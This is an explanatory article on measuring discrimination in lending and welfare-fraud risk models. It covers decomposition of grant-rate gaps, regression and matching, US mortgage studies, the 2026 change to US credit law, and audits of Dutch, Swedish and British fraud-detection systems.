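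When no single measure is clearly right, reporting several at least shows the trade-off. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports the gaps in both grant rates and equalised odds for each of the eight domains it tests. It also cites a hiring study in which Sariola and co-authors resampled the data to equalise the groups' base rates. The usual measures then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies, which are experiments that compare how employers respond to similar applicants.

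## Differences that can be explained or justified

A gap in grant rates can arise because the two communities apply for different things or have different qualifications. In 2011 Žliobaitė and colleagues worked out how to split Disc into a part that these differences explain and a part that they don't. Whether an explanation also justifies the gap is a legal question, and American regulators changed their position on it in 2026.

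### Splitting the gap into two parts

Suppose that the invented lender grants 80% of applications for secured loans, which give it a claim on the borrower's property, and 40% of applications for unsecured ones. It applies these rates to both communities, but they ask for different loans:

| | Secured loans | Unsecured loans | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived community | 80 of 100 granted | 120 of 300 granted | 50% |
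| Favoured community | 360 of 450 granted | 60 of 150 granted | 70% |

Žliobaitė and colleagues call an attribute like the type of loan explanatory. The part of Disc that it explains is

Σ [P(e | favoured) − P(e | deprived)] × P*(e)

where the sum runs over the attribute's values e, and P*(e) is the grant rate that everyone with that value would face under equal treatment. Of the favoured applicants, 75% asked for a secured loan, against 25% of the deprived ones. The explained part is therefore (0.75 − 0.25) × 0.80 + (0.25 − 0.75) × 0.40 = 0.20, which is the whole of Disc.

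The best-known real case of this kind is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments, however, women had a small but statistically significant advantage. They had tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into.

A gap can also be partly explained. Suppose that the lender holds deprived applicants to a higher standard for both types of loan, and that the totals stay the same:

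| | Deprived community | Favoured community | Average rate, P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured loans | 130 of 200 (65%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 72.5% |
| Unsecured loans | 70 of 200 (35%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 42.5% |
| Both | 200 of 400 (50%) | 420 of 600 (70%) | |

Two thirds of the favoured applicants and half of the deprived ones now ask for secured loans. The explained part of the gap is (2/3 − 1/2) × (0.725 − 0.425), or 5 points. The other 15 points are unexplained and equal the gap within each type of loan.

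The result depends on how the analyst sets P*. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the plain average of the two communities' rates because pooling all the applicants can understate the unexplained difference. In their example, a university admits 15% of women and 25% of men to medicine, and 35% of women and 45% of men to computer science. Of 1,000 women, 800 apply to medicine and 200 to computer science, while of 1,000 men, 200 apply to medicine and 800 to computer science. Disc is 22 points. With plain averages, 12 points are explained and 10 are not, which matches the 10-point gap between men and women in each programme. Pooling gives admission rates of 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. Medicine then looks more selective than it would be under equal treatment, because most of its applicants are women, whom the university disfavours. This reduces the unexplained part to about 6 points.

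Plain averages can change the total number of approvals. In the table above, they would produce 605 loans instead of 620. Žliobaitė and colleagues accept this for credit, where a lender can approve everyone who meets its standard, but think a fixed total may suit scholarships and university places better.

The split is also useful when Disc has the wrong sign. If 800 of the women had chosen computer science and 800 of the men medicine, with admission rates unchanged, the university would have admitted 31% of women and 29% of men. Disc would be −2 points, although women's admission rate would still be 10 points lower than men's in each programme.

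An analyst can put any attribute into the formula, even an unsuitable one. In the Adult data, the column that identifies husbands and wives explains much of the income gap between the sexes, but mostly because those labels indicate a person's sex. Working hours are a more reasonable candidate, since the women in the file work 36.4 hours a week on average and the men 42.4. However, employers may have offered women fewer hours. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of explanatory attribute to the law or to experts in the field, because it cannot be determined from the data.

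### When the lender influences the explanation

The split assumes that applicants chose their type of loan themselves. Suppose instead that 300 of the 400 deprived applicants came in for a secured loan, the same 75% as in the favoured community, and that loan officers talked 200 of them into applying for an unsecured one. Without this steering, at the lender's usual approval rates, the deprived community would have received 240 secured and 40 unsecured loans, a grant rate of 70%. Steering would then account for the entire 20-point gap, yet the unexplained part would still be zero, because the lender approved each type of loan at the same rate in both communities.

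Žliobaitė and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that any discrimination in the records comes directly from the sensitive attribute and not through the explanatory one. An analyst who suspects steering needs evidence from before the application, such as a record of the product each person first asked about. If such records showed that officers had redirected 100 people instead of 200, steering would account for 10 of the 20 points and the applicants' own choices for the other 10.

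### Regression and matching

Lenders consider many attributes at once, and dividing applicants by all of them leaves too few people in each cell. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 cells, more than the invented lender has applicants. Regression deals with this by fitting one equation to all the records. For the lender that holds deprived applicants to a higher standard, the equation is

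grant rate = 80 − 15 × deprived − 30 × unsecured

where "deprived" and "unsecured" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. It reproduces all four grant rates in the table, and the 15 is the adjusted gap. For the lender that treats both communities alike, the number in front of "deprived" would be zero. In the usual test, as Žliobaitė describes it, the analyst checks whether this coefficient differs significantly from zero.

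The equation assumes that the effects add up in the same way for everyone. If a lender penalised deprived applicants only when they asked for unsecured loans, a single coefficient for deprivation would spread the penalty over secured and unsecured loans. The analyst would have to let the coefficient differ by loan type to find out which loans carry the penalty.

Matching uses no equation. The analyst pairs each deprived applicant with a favoured applicant who has the same relevant attributes, and compares their outcomes. This requires enough comparable people. At the even-handed lender, 300 deprived applicants asked for unsecured loans but only 150 favoured ones did, so each of the 150 would have to be matched twice. Žliobaitė describes an extreme case, in which all the non-white residents of a city live in one neighbourhood and all the white residents in another. If a lender rejects everyone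 in the first and accepts everyone in the second, comparing each person with their nearest neighbours will show perfectly consistent decisions.

When exact matches are scarce, analysts often match on a propensity score, the probability that a person belongs to the deprived community given their other attributes. At the even-handed lender, the score is 18% for people who want a secured loan (100 of 550) and 67% for those who want an unsecured one (300 of 450). The analyst groups applicants with similar scores into bands and computes Disc within each band. Calders and four co-authors did this with five bands in 2013.

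Situation testing estimates the share of rejected applicants from the deprived community who appear to have suffered discrimination. For each of them, the analyst finds the most similar applicants in both the deprived and the favoured community and checks whether those from the favoured community did better by more than a set margin. The share measures how widespread unequal treatment is, but not how large the differences are.

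Auditors of a computer program can create a matching applicant for comparison, which they cannot do for officials' past decisions. Agarwal and colleagues did this by swapping the neighbourhood figures in real mortgage applications. When a language model denied both versions, it gave more reasons on average for the one from the minority neighbourhood in nearly every combination of state and group. Some of these differences were small. The largest for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.46 reasons against 2.27, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

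### Adjusted gaps in American mortgage lending

How much adjustment reduces a gap depends on which facts the analyst can observe. Lenders' mortgage reports to the US government did not include credit scores until 2018. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024) used the expanded reports for 2018 and 2019 and found that controlling for credit score, debt payments relative to income, and loan size relative to the home's value roughly halved the gaps in denial rates. For several groups, even a hypothetical unobserved factor as closely tied to race and to approval as credit score would not fully explain the remaining gap.

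*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, by the economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, analysed nearly 9 million applications from the same two years and reached a more favourable view of lenders. The reports also contain the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, the race-blind programs that assess applications for government-backed loans. Lenders may depart from these recommendations, and they denied 18% of black and 8% of white applicants. The gap to white applicants, in percentage points, shrank as the economists added controls:

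| Comparison | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Also similar credit score, debt, loan-to-value ratio, income, county and lender | 2 | 1 |

The fully adjusted gap for Asian applicants was 1.4 points. An earlier study by Munnell and colleagues, which also had detailed underwriting data, found a gap of about 8 points for black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s. Bhutta and his co-authors attribute the decline to lenders' better compliance with the law.

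They think that even the remaining 1 to 2 points overstate unequal treatment. Their first piece of evidence is that the automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded finances. Since the systems do not use race, this gap must reflect differences that the mortgage reports omit, such as cash reserves. The evidence applies only to black applicants, because the corresponding gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were close to zero.

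The economists also compared the 100 largest lenders. For each of the three minority groups, at least 85 of these lenders had an unexplained gap above zero. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants tended to have larger unexplained gaps, with a correlation of 0.63 for black applicants. The least strict lenders had gaps near zero. Strict lenders' loans also went into arrears less often, even after the economists adjusted for the borrowers' recorded finances. This fits the theory that strict lenders apply tougher standards to risks that the data omit, and that minority applicants meet those standards less often.

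The same pattern could also arise because a lender that rejects many people whom the automated system would accept has more opportunities to treat applicants unequally. Bhutta and colleagues looked for signs of unequal treatment and mostly found none. The unexplained gaps were no smaller at online lenders, where applicants do not meet a loan officer, and no larger in markets where a few lenders dominate. They did find that minority borrowers received poorer service. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, and poor service could produce both.

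Studies without data on credit scores find much larger adjusted gaps. Bhutta and colleagues cite two, with gaps of 7 to 10 points, and *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial* found 7.8. One of the two studies they cite still concludes, from differences in when loans close within a month, that unequal treatment causes at least half of its gap. The version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 keeps the estimate of 1 to 2 points. It is the best evidence among these studies on whether lenders treated applicants with the same finances differently, because its data include most of what the lender saw.

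### The dispute over control variables

Adding controls does not always improve an estimate of discrimination. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two opposite errors. Leaving out a legitimate factor that the lender considered, such as payment history, may produce an adjusted gap that suggests discrimination where there is none. Including a factor that is irrelevant to the decision, or that is a proxy for group membership, may make the gap disappear even though the discrimination is real.

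Controlling for a variable can hide discrimination when that variable is part of the policy being challenged. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court established disparate impact, the company required a high school diploma for promotion. This requirement excluded many black employees, and the court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have reduced the estimated racial gap and hidden the effect that the employees complained about. Controlling for neighbourhood would hide redlining in the same way.

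Jung and colleagues propose controlling for risk alone. The analyst uses all available information, including race, to estimate each person's chance of repaying, then compares grant rates between groups among people with the same estimated chance. The last step is to test how strong an unobserved factor would have to be to change the result. For the even-handed lender, this method can give a very different answer from controlling for loan type. If secured and unsecured loans are equally likely to be repaid, every applicant has the same risk and the adjusted gap is the full 20 points. If unsecured loans are riskier and the lender's decisions depend only on that risk, the adjusted gap is zero.

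One study tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. It found that police searched black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying one. These gaps were substantially larger than those from an ordinary regression with every available control. The method is harder to apply to lending, because repayment records leave out rejected applicants and may be biased.

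The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler check for a double standard, which is to compare how often the borrowers in each community repay. Jung and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose that white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants either 99% or 50%. If a lender approves everyone above 90%, its black borrowers will repay more often. The lender will then seem to have demanded more of black applicants, although the threshold was the same for both groups.

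Controlling for credit scores is disputed because a score can reflect earlier discrimination, as when someone whom employers discriminated against falls behind on debts. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge this and measure only what lenders add to earlier disadvantages, so their 2-point gap does not contradict the raw gap of 9 points. Controlling for the score is appropriate for testing whether a lender treated similar applicants alike, but not for measuring how much harder it is for black families to get a mortgage.

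Bhutta and colleagues infer that stricter enforcement of fair lending law can do little to narrow the gap in denials. This follows if enforcement means catching lenders who treat similar applicants differently, but not if it also covers rules that disadvantage a group without good reason. They themselves note that lenders often demand more of applicants than the automated systems do, and that these demands may not be entirely justified when the government carries most of the credit risk.

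### Business need and less discriminatory alternatives

American courts and regulators assess disparate impact in three steps. The claimant first shows that a particular policy disadvantages a protected group. The lender then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory way to meet that need. Fagan cites an example from the official commentary on Regulation B, which applied this standard to credit before 2026. A minimum income for an overdraft facility may exclude women and minority applicants more often than others, but it was likely to be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

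The even-handed lender, with its 20-point gap, could defend its stricter treatment of unsecured loans by showing that they cause larger losses. Suppose the claimant then shows that taking rent payments into account would let the lender make the same 620 loans with the same expected losses, but 230 of them to deprived applicants instead of 200. The grant rates would be 57.5% for deprived applicants and 65% for the others, so Disc would fall to 7.5 points, and the lender would have difficulty defending its existing policy. If the alternative raised losses, the outcome would depend on how much loss the law expects a lender to accept. Fagan suggests that lawmakers could limit the use of proxies where the loss of accuracy is small.

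Fagan also discusses who should have to find the alternative. This is usually the claimant's task, although the lender has the model and the data. Fagan would leave it to claimants as long as they get access to data for testing, doubting that a lender would search hard for evidence against itself. Without that access, the third step is of little use to a rejected applicant.

### Objective justification in EU law

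Under EU Directive 2000/43 on racial and ethnic origin, a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. For the invented lender, limiting losses would be a legitimate aim. Stricter treatment of unsecured loans would be appropriate if it limits losses, and necessary only if no less harmful rule would do so equally well.

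Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the directive requires the other side to prove that there was none. A lender must then show that its rule was necessary, whereas in the United States the claimant generally has to find the better alternative. This makes a measured gap more useful to a European claimant, who may be able to use it to shift the burden of proof.

The Court of Justice applied the test in 2015 to a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, and at about 1.70 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The court accepted that aim as legitimate but told the Bulgarian court to check whether other measures would have worked. The Bulgarian court also had to check whether the harm to the residents was out of proportion to the benefit, which means a rule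 can fail even when no equally effective alternative exists.

The justification is available only for indirect discrimination. A lender could not defend using ethnic origin itself as a criterion by showing that it predicts default. Analysts who use a regression to support a justification should therefore leave out controls that amount to using ethnic origin, and defend each of the others as a legitimate and necessary criterion.

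### The 2026 change to US credit law

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has abandoned the three-step standard for credit. It proposed the change on 13 November 2025 (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026) and adopted it despite receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), appeared on 22 April 2026 and took effect on 21 July.

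The rule removes the effects test, a provision that had been in Regulation B since 1977, and states that the Act does not allow disparate-impact liability. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts the special credit programmes that for-profit lenders can offer to disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes the change as part of a government-wide effort that began with an executive order in April 2025. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

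The bureau's case rests mainly on the wording of the Act. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports the bureau's argument that the Supreme Court has not held that disparate-impact claims exist under every anti-discrimination law. When the court allowed such claims for housing in 2015, it relied on a phrase in the Fair Housing Act about making a home "otherwise" unavailable, which points to consequences as well as motives. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other protected grounds, which can naturally be read as referring to the reason for a decision. The bureau adds that clearer obligations will make it easier for lenders to comply.

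The opposing argument relies on what Congress intended and on what it later left unchanged. The 1977 provision stated that the Act's legislative history showed Congress intended an effects test. NCLC, which represents plaintiffs in a suit against the rule, argues that Congress, courts and regulators, including the bureau under three earlier administrations, have consistently supported this reading for 50 years. This history is strong evidence of how officials understood the Act but weaker evidence of what it says, and the present Supreme Court tends to give more weight to text than to legislative history. The outcome is therefore hard to predict, and Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considered it unclear whether courts would agree with the bureau.

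Courts do not have to follow the bureau's reading, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies when a law is ambiguous. Rejected applicants can sue lenders under the Act without the government's help, and can still argue that it covers disparate impact. However, the Act protects lenders who rely in good faith on an official rule, so a lender may escape liability for what it did while the rule was in force, even if a court later rejects the bureau's reading.

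The rule also affects which measurement is useful. To prove intentional discrimination, a claimant compares applicants who are alike in everything the lender considered, and an unexplained gap suggests that group membership played a part. That comparison would show no such gap for the even-handed lender, since it applied the same rates to both communities. Under the bureau's reading, its treatment of unsecured loans would be unlawful only if the lender had adopted it to disadvantage the deprived community. Under the old standard, a claimant could have challenged the policy itself, and controlling for loan type would have been as misleading as controlling for diplomas in *Griggs*.

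### Lawsuits and state rules

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts community developers sued in October, asking a federal court to stop the changes. In the press release by Rouzer, they raise practical objections. They say that the old ban on discouragement prevented lenders from avoiding black communities when choosing where to open branches or advertise, and that the special credit programmes helped people overcome the effects of past discrimination. They also warn that discrimination continues in disguised forms in financial products that use AI.

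As evidence, the press release states that lenders denied mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants in 2023, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. The adjusted mortgage studies also find such a gap but disagree about its size, and Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least some of it to unobserved risk. A residual gap is relevant to how much protection borrowers could lose if the bureau prevails, but it does not help to decide what the Act means.

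Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the case as widening an existing legal battle. Lenders have been operating under the rule since it took effect in July, while the plaintiffs try to overturn it.

States can keep their own standards, and some, including Illinois and California, have disparate-impact laws that go further than federal law. In September, the Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, challenged New Jersey's disparate-impact rule in federal court. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

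The objection is convincing against a lender that would close a gap by setting a separate threshold for each race. It is less convincing against one that searches for a model with a smaller gap and applies it to everyone, because that model need not use any applicant's race. Legal scholars disagree about whether choosing a model with its racial effects in mind is itself discrimination, and Fagan cites authors on both sides. If courts decide that it is, lenders could still measure the gap but would have much less freedom to act on the result.

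## Fraud checks on people who receive benefits

When a benefits agency checks for fraud, the bad outcome for a claimant is being flagged for investigation. Several European agencies have used models that give each claimant a risk score and flag the people with the highest scores. A flag doesn't stop payments by itself, but investigators may then demand bank statements and visit the claimant's home. If they find even a small mistake, the claimant may have to repay a large sum.

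Disc works as before, but flags are rare, so auditors of fraud checks mostly divide one flag rate by the other.

A lender learns whether people repay only if it approves their loans, whereas a benefits agency learns whether claimants broke the rules only if it investigates them. By investigating the claimants it flags, the agency can count how many flags were wrong. But unless it also investigates some claimants at random, it doesn't know how many rule-breakers it missed or how common rule-breaking is in either group.

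### Feedback from selective investigation

Suppose that an agency has 10,000 claimants in each of two communities, and that 5% of each break the rules. It investigates twice as many people in the deprived community, choosing them at random within each community:

| | Rule-breakers | Investigated | Found | Found per claimant | Found per investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived community | 500 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.5% | 5% |
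| Favoured community | 500 | 500 | 25 | 0.25% | 5% |

As in the earlier example of unequal checks, recorded fraud per claimant is twice as high in the deprived community. If the agency divides next year's 1,500 investigations in proportion to the fraud it found, it will again investigate 1,000 people in the deprived community and 500 in the other. It will find about 50 cases in the first and 25 in the second, and take this as confirmation that fraud is more common in the deprived community. Even if the imbalance began by accident, the records will give the agency no reason to correct it. If the agency instead sends all 1,500 investigations to the deprived community, it will find about 75 cases there and none in the other, where 500 people are still breaking the rules.

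Dividing the cases found by investigations instead of claimants gives the correct rate here, 5% for both communities, only because the agency chose people at random within each community. In practice, agencies also follow up anonymous tips and run themed investigations, which check everyone of a certain description. Suppose that investigations find fraud 40% of the time after a tip and 10% of the time when they are themed. The agency investigates 100 women, 80 after tips and the rest in themed investigations, and 100 men, 20 after tips and the rest in themed investigations. It will find 34 cases among the women (32 + 2) and 16 among the men (8 + 8). A model that learns from these 200 records will treat women as about twice as risky, although the whole difference comes from how the agency chose whom to investigate.

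A random sample avoids both errors. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen claimants in each community would find about 50 cases in each, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But it would also subject about 1,900 people who did nothing wrong to an investigation.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded their benefits back, a scandal that led the government to resign in January 2021. The tax authority used a machine learning model, among other methods, to choose which parents to investigate. According to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch media criticised this model for using income and whether a parent was a Dutch national. The tax authority abandoned the model after the scandal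 broke, and it remains unclear how large a role the model played.

When a model uses nationality as an input, it is easy to demonstrate a difference in treatment, because two parents who differ only in nationality can get different scores. But the list of inputs doesn't show how large the difference was or how many parents it affected. To measure that, an analyst would need the flag rates for Dutch and non-Dutch parents, and access to the model to test how the score changes when only nationality changes.

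### Rotterdam's welfare model

Braun and colleagues at the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports ran such tests on a model from the city of Rotterdam and published the results with WIRED in 2023. Rotterdam had about 30,000 people on welfare, and from 2017 to 2021 its model ranked them using 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. After a long negotiation, the city gave the journalists the model and its code. It refused to release the training data, but had accidentally left them in the source code of a file of charts.

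Braun and colleagues used two tests. They compared how often the model put people from different groups among the riskiest 10%, which is statistical parity for flags. They also made copies of the dataset in which only one attribute differed, for example one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and compared the scores. The results differed considerably:

| Comparison | Real records | Only this attribute changed |
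|---|---|---|
| Parents' share of flags, relative to their share of the data | almost 1.7 | 1.09 (one child) |
| Flag rate of people who hadn't passed the Dutch language requirement, relative to those who had | almost 2 | more than 1.5 |
| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |

Being a parent had little effect by itself. Most of the difference came from attributes that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Other attributes hid part of the effect of sex, perhaps because the women had better Dutch on average. Women were about 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

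The language results matter most for ethnic discrimination, because the data didn't record ethnic origin. When the journalists set all of the roughly 20 language inputs to poor Dutch, people were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as when they set them to good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selection by language indirect discrimination on the ground of origin. Rotterdam eventually acknowledged that its language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

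The largest gaps came from combining attributes. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man. But these profiles are invented, and some combinations, such as a person over 60 with a small child, may be rare or impossible among real claimants. The figure measures the model's response to these profiles, and the gap between the real groups could be smaller.

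The training data were poorly suited to this kind of model. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the city's random sample, because the data combined random checks with cases from tips and themed investigations. Only 52 people were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative dataset. Yet age was by far the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores. With so few examples, it may have learned to do this from chance patterns.

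Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. If random checks uncover a violation in 21% of cases, checks on people selected by the model would uncover one in about 32%, so roughly two thirds of those people would have done nothing wrong. The violations also included failing to report a change in living situation or finances, which may not be deliberate.

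The journalists had no labels showing who had broken the rules, so they could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether women had more violations or whether innocent women were more likely to be flagged than innocent men. The tests cover only the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021, which shared about 70% of its inputs with the version from 2017 and 2018.

Rotterdam defended the purpose of the checks, arguing that finding unreported changes early keeps people from receiving too much or too little for a long time and makes the eventual correction less painful. It didn't dispute the findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. The city changed the model's inputs four times before abandoning it in 2021. According to the WIRED article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, the city paused the model after outside auditors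 found that citizens couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The code included a script for checking whether a sex, age group or district was over-represented among the people flagged, but the city never ran it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam, by contrast, tested for bias from the start and changed its model when it found some. Its Smart Check model assessed new welfare applications and flagged those that needed closer review. It used 15 inputs, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic origin. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

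Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, published in 2025, gives four measures for the original model. Unlike in Rotterdam, the data included a judgement on whether each application deserved investigation, so a wrong flag can be counted:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
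| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (false positive share) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who merited no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, since their flags were more often mistaken. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation. When such rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every measure at once. The rates may be biased, because they came from past investigations in which caseworkers may have been quicker to suspect non-Dutch people. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

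Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts check the results, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city's caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

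The city then reweighted the training data. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among the other applications. When the city tested the new model on data from the same period, the two groups had almost equal false positive shares. The result supported Amsterdam's claim in its public register of algorithms that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

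Between June and August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on every incoming application, and the bias changed direction. Applicants with Dutch nationality were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased instead of decreasing, while the chance that an investigation found something hardly changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

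Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was probably too low for real applications, because more than half of the training data was labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting equalised the wrong flags for one set of past applications, but this didn't guarantee the same result for other applicants. Because the model completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, the city couldn't tell how they would have treated the same people.

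Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew too, because the city had corrected only for nationality. The theorems rule out closing every gap with an imperfect model when groups differ in how often they merit investigation. But a more accurate model, which Amsterdam didn't have, can narrow several gaps together, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias in that case always increases another.

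European data protection law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so they designed the tests and the city ran them. The city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report, but the general pattern was the same.

### Dutch student grants

An indirect effect can occur without a computer model. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency for student finance, DUO, used a short list of rules to find students who claimed the grant for living away from home while living with their parents. Students got a higher risk score if they were in vocational education, were younger, or lived close to their parents' address. DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

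The profile came under suspicion in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about their clients in disputes with DUO. According to the Algorithm Audit report that DUO then commissioned, 367 of the 376 students (97.6%) had a migration background. This figure covers only students who had already lost their grant and found a lawyer, so it doesn't measure flag rates. It leaves out everyone whom DUO checked without consequences or who accepted the decision.

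To measure flag rates, the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit used data linkage, with Statistics Netherlands supplying group totals on students' origins. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analysed 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019, comparing how often students with a non-European migration background and those with a Dutch or European background were classified as high-risk. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that students in the non-European group were twice as likely to be labelled high-risk, and that inspectors visited them more often even when their risk score was low.

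The profile can't explain the extra visits to low-risk students, so something in how officials chose whom to visit added to its effect. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, it was already known in 2010 that staff mainly chose vocational students with non-Dutch-sounding surnames for home visits, which fits this explanation. Human judgement, which agencies often present as the safeguard against a biased model, seems to have made the gap larger here.

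Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the disadvantaged groups without any data on origin. Their program repeatedly splits the students into clusters to find ones with unusual rates of high-risk labels, then tests the differences on records it didn't use for the splitting. The worst-affected cluster contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the groups identified with the linked data from Statistics Netherlands. This match is unsurprising, because the profile itself scored students on education, distance and age. The linked data were still needed to connect these features with origin.

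These figures don't show whether abuse of the grant was equally common in both groups, but the Dutch data protection authority's objection doesn't depend on that. A rule needs supporting evidence to pass the European test of objective justification. According to DataGuidance, the authority found that DUO had based its criteria on "experience and common sense" without an objective justification, and that about 21,500 students underwent checks between 2013 and 2022.

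The minister scrapped the profile in 2023 and DUO switched to random checks. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and set aside €61 million for compensation. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls the system discriminatory because it made students from racialised groups more likely to be labelled high-risk. In June 2026, according to Cursor's *State Commission*, a Dutch state commission on discrimination recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling altogether, because even criteria such as postcode, income or education can lead to unlawful discrimination.

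### Sweden's social insurance agency

Sweden's social insurance agency also uses an algorithm to choose people for benefit fraud investigations. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* found that it disproportionately targeted marginalised groups, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The article gives no flag rates, and "disproportionately" doesn't show how large the gap was or whether flags on these groups were more often mistaken, so the Swedish result can't be ranked against the Dutch ones.

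### Universal Credit advances in the UK

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, has published its own analysis. New claimants wait several weeks for their first payment and can ask for a repayable advance. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that about 100,000 advances in 18 months were suspected frauds. In 2021, DWP introduced a machine learning model that sends requests it rates as risky to an official before payment.

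DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers the year to March 2025. It compares groups on two ratios. The referral ratio is how often the model sent a group's requests to an official, divided by the rate for a comparison group. The correct-referral ratio is the share of those referrals that officials then refused, again divided by the comparison group's share. DWP calls a ratio notable if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, an adaptation of the four-fifths rule. Multiplying the two ratios gives the relative number of refused referrals per request, shown in the last column:

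| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
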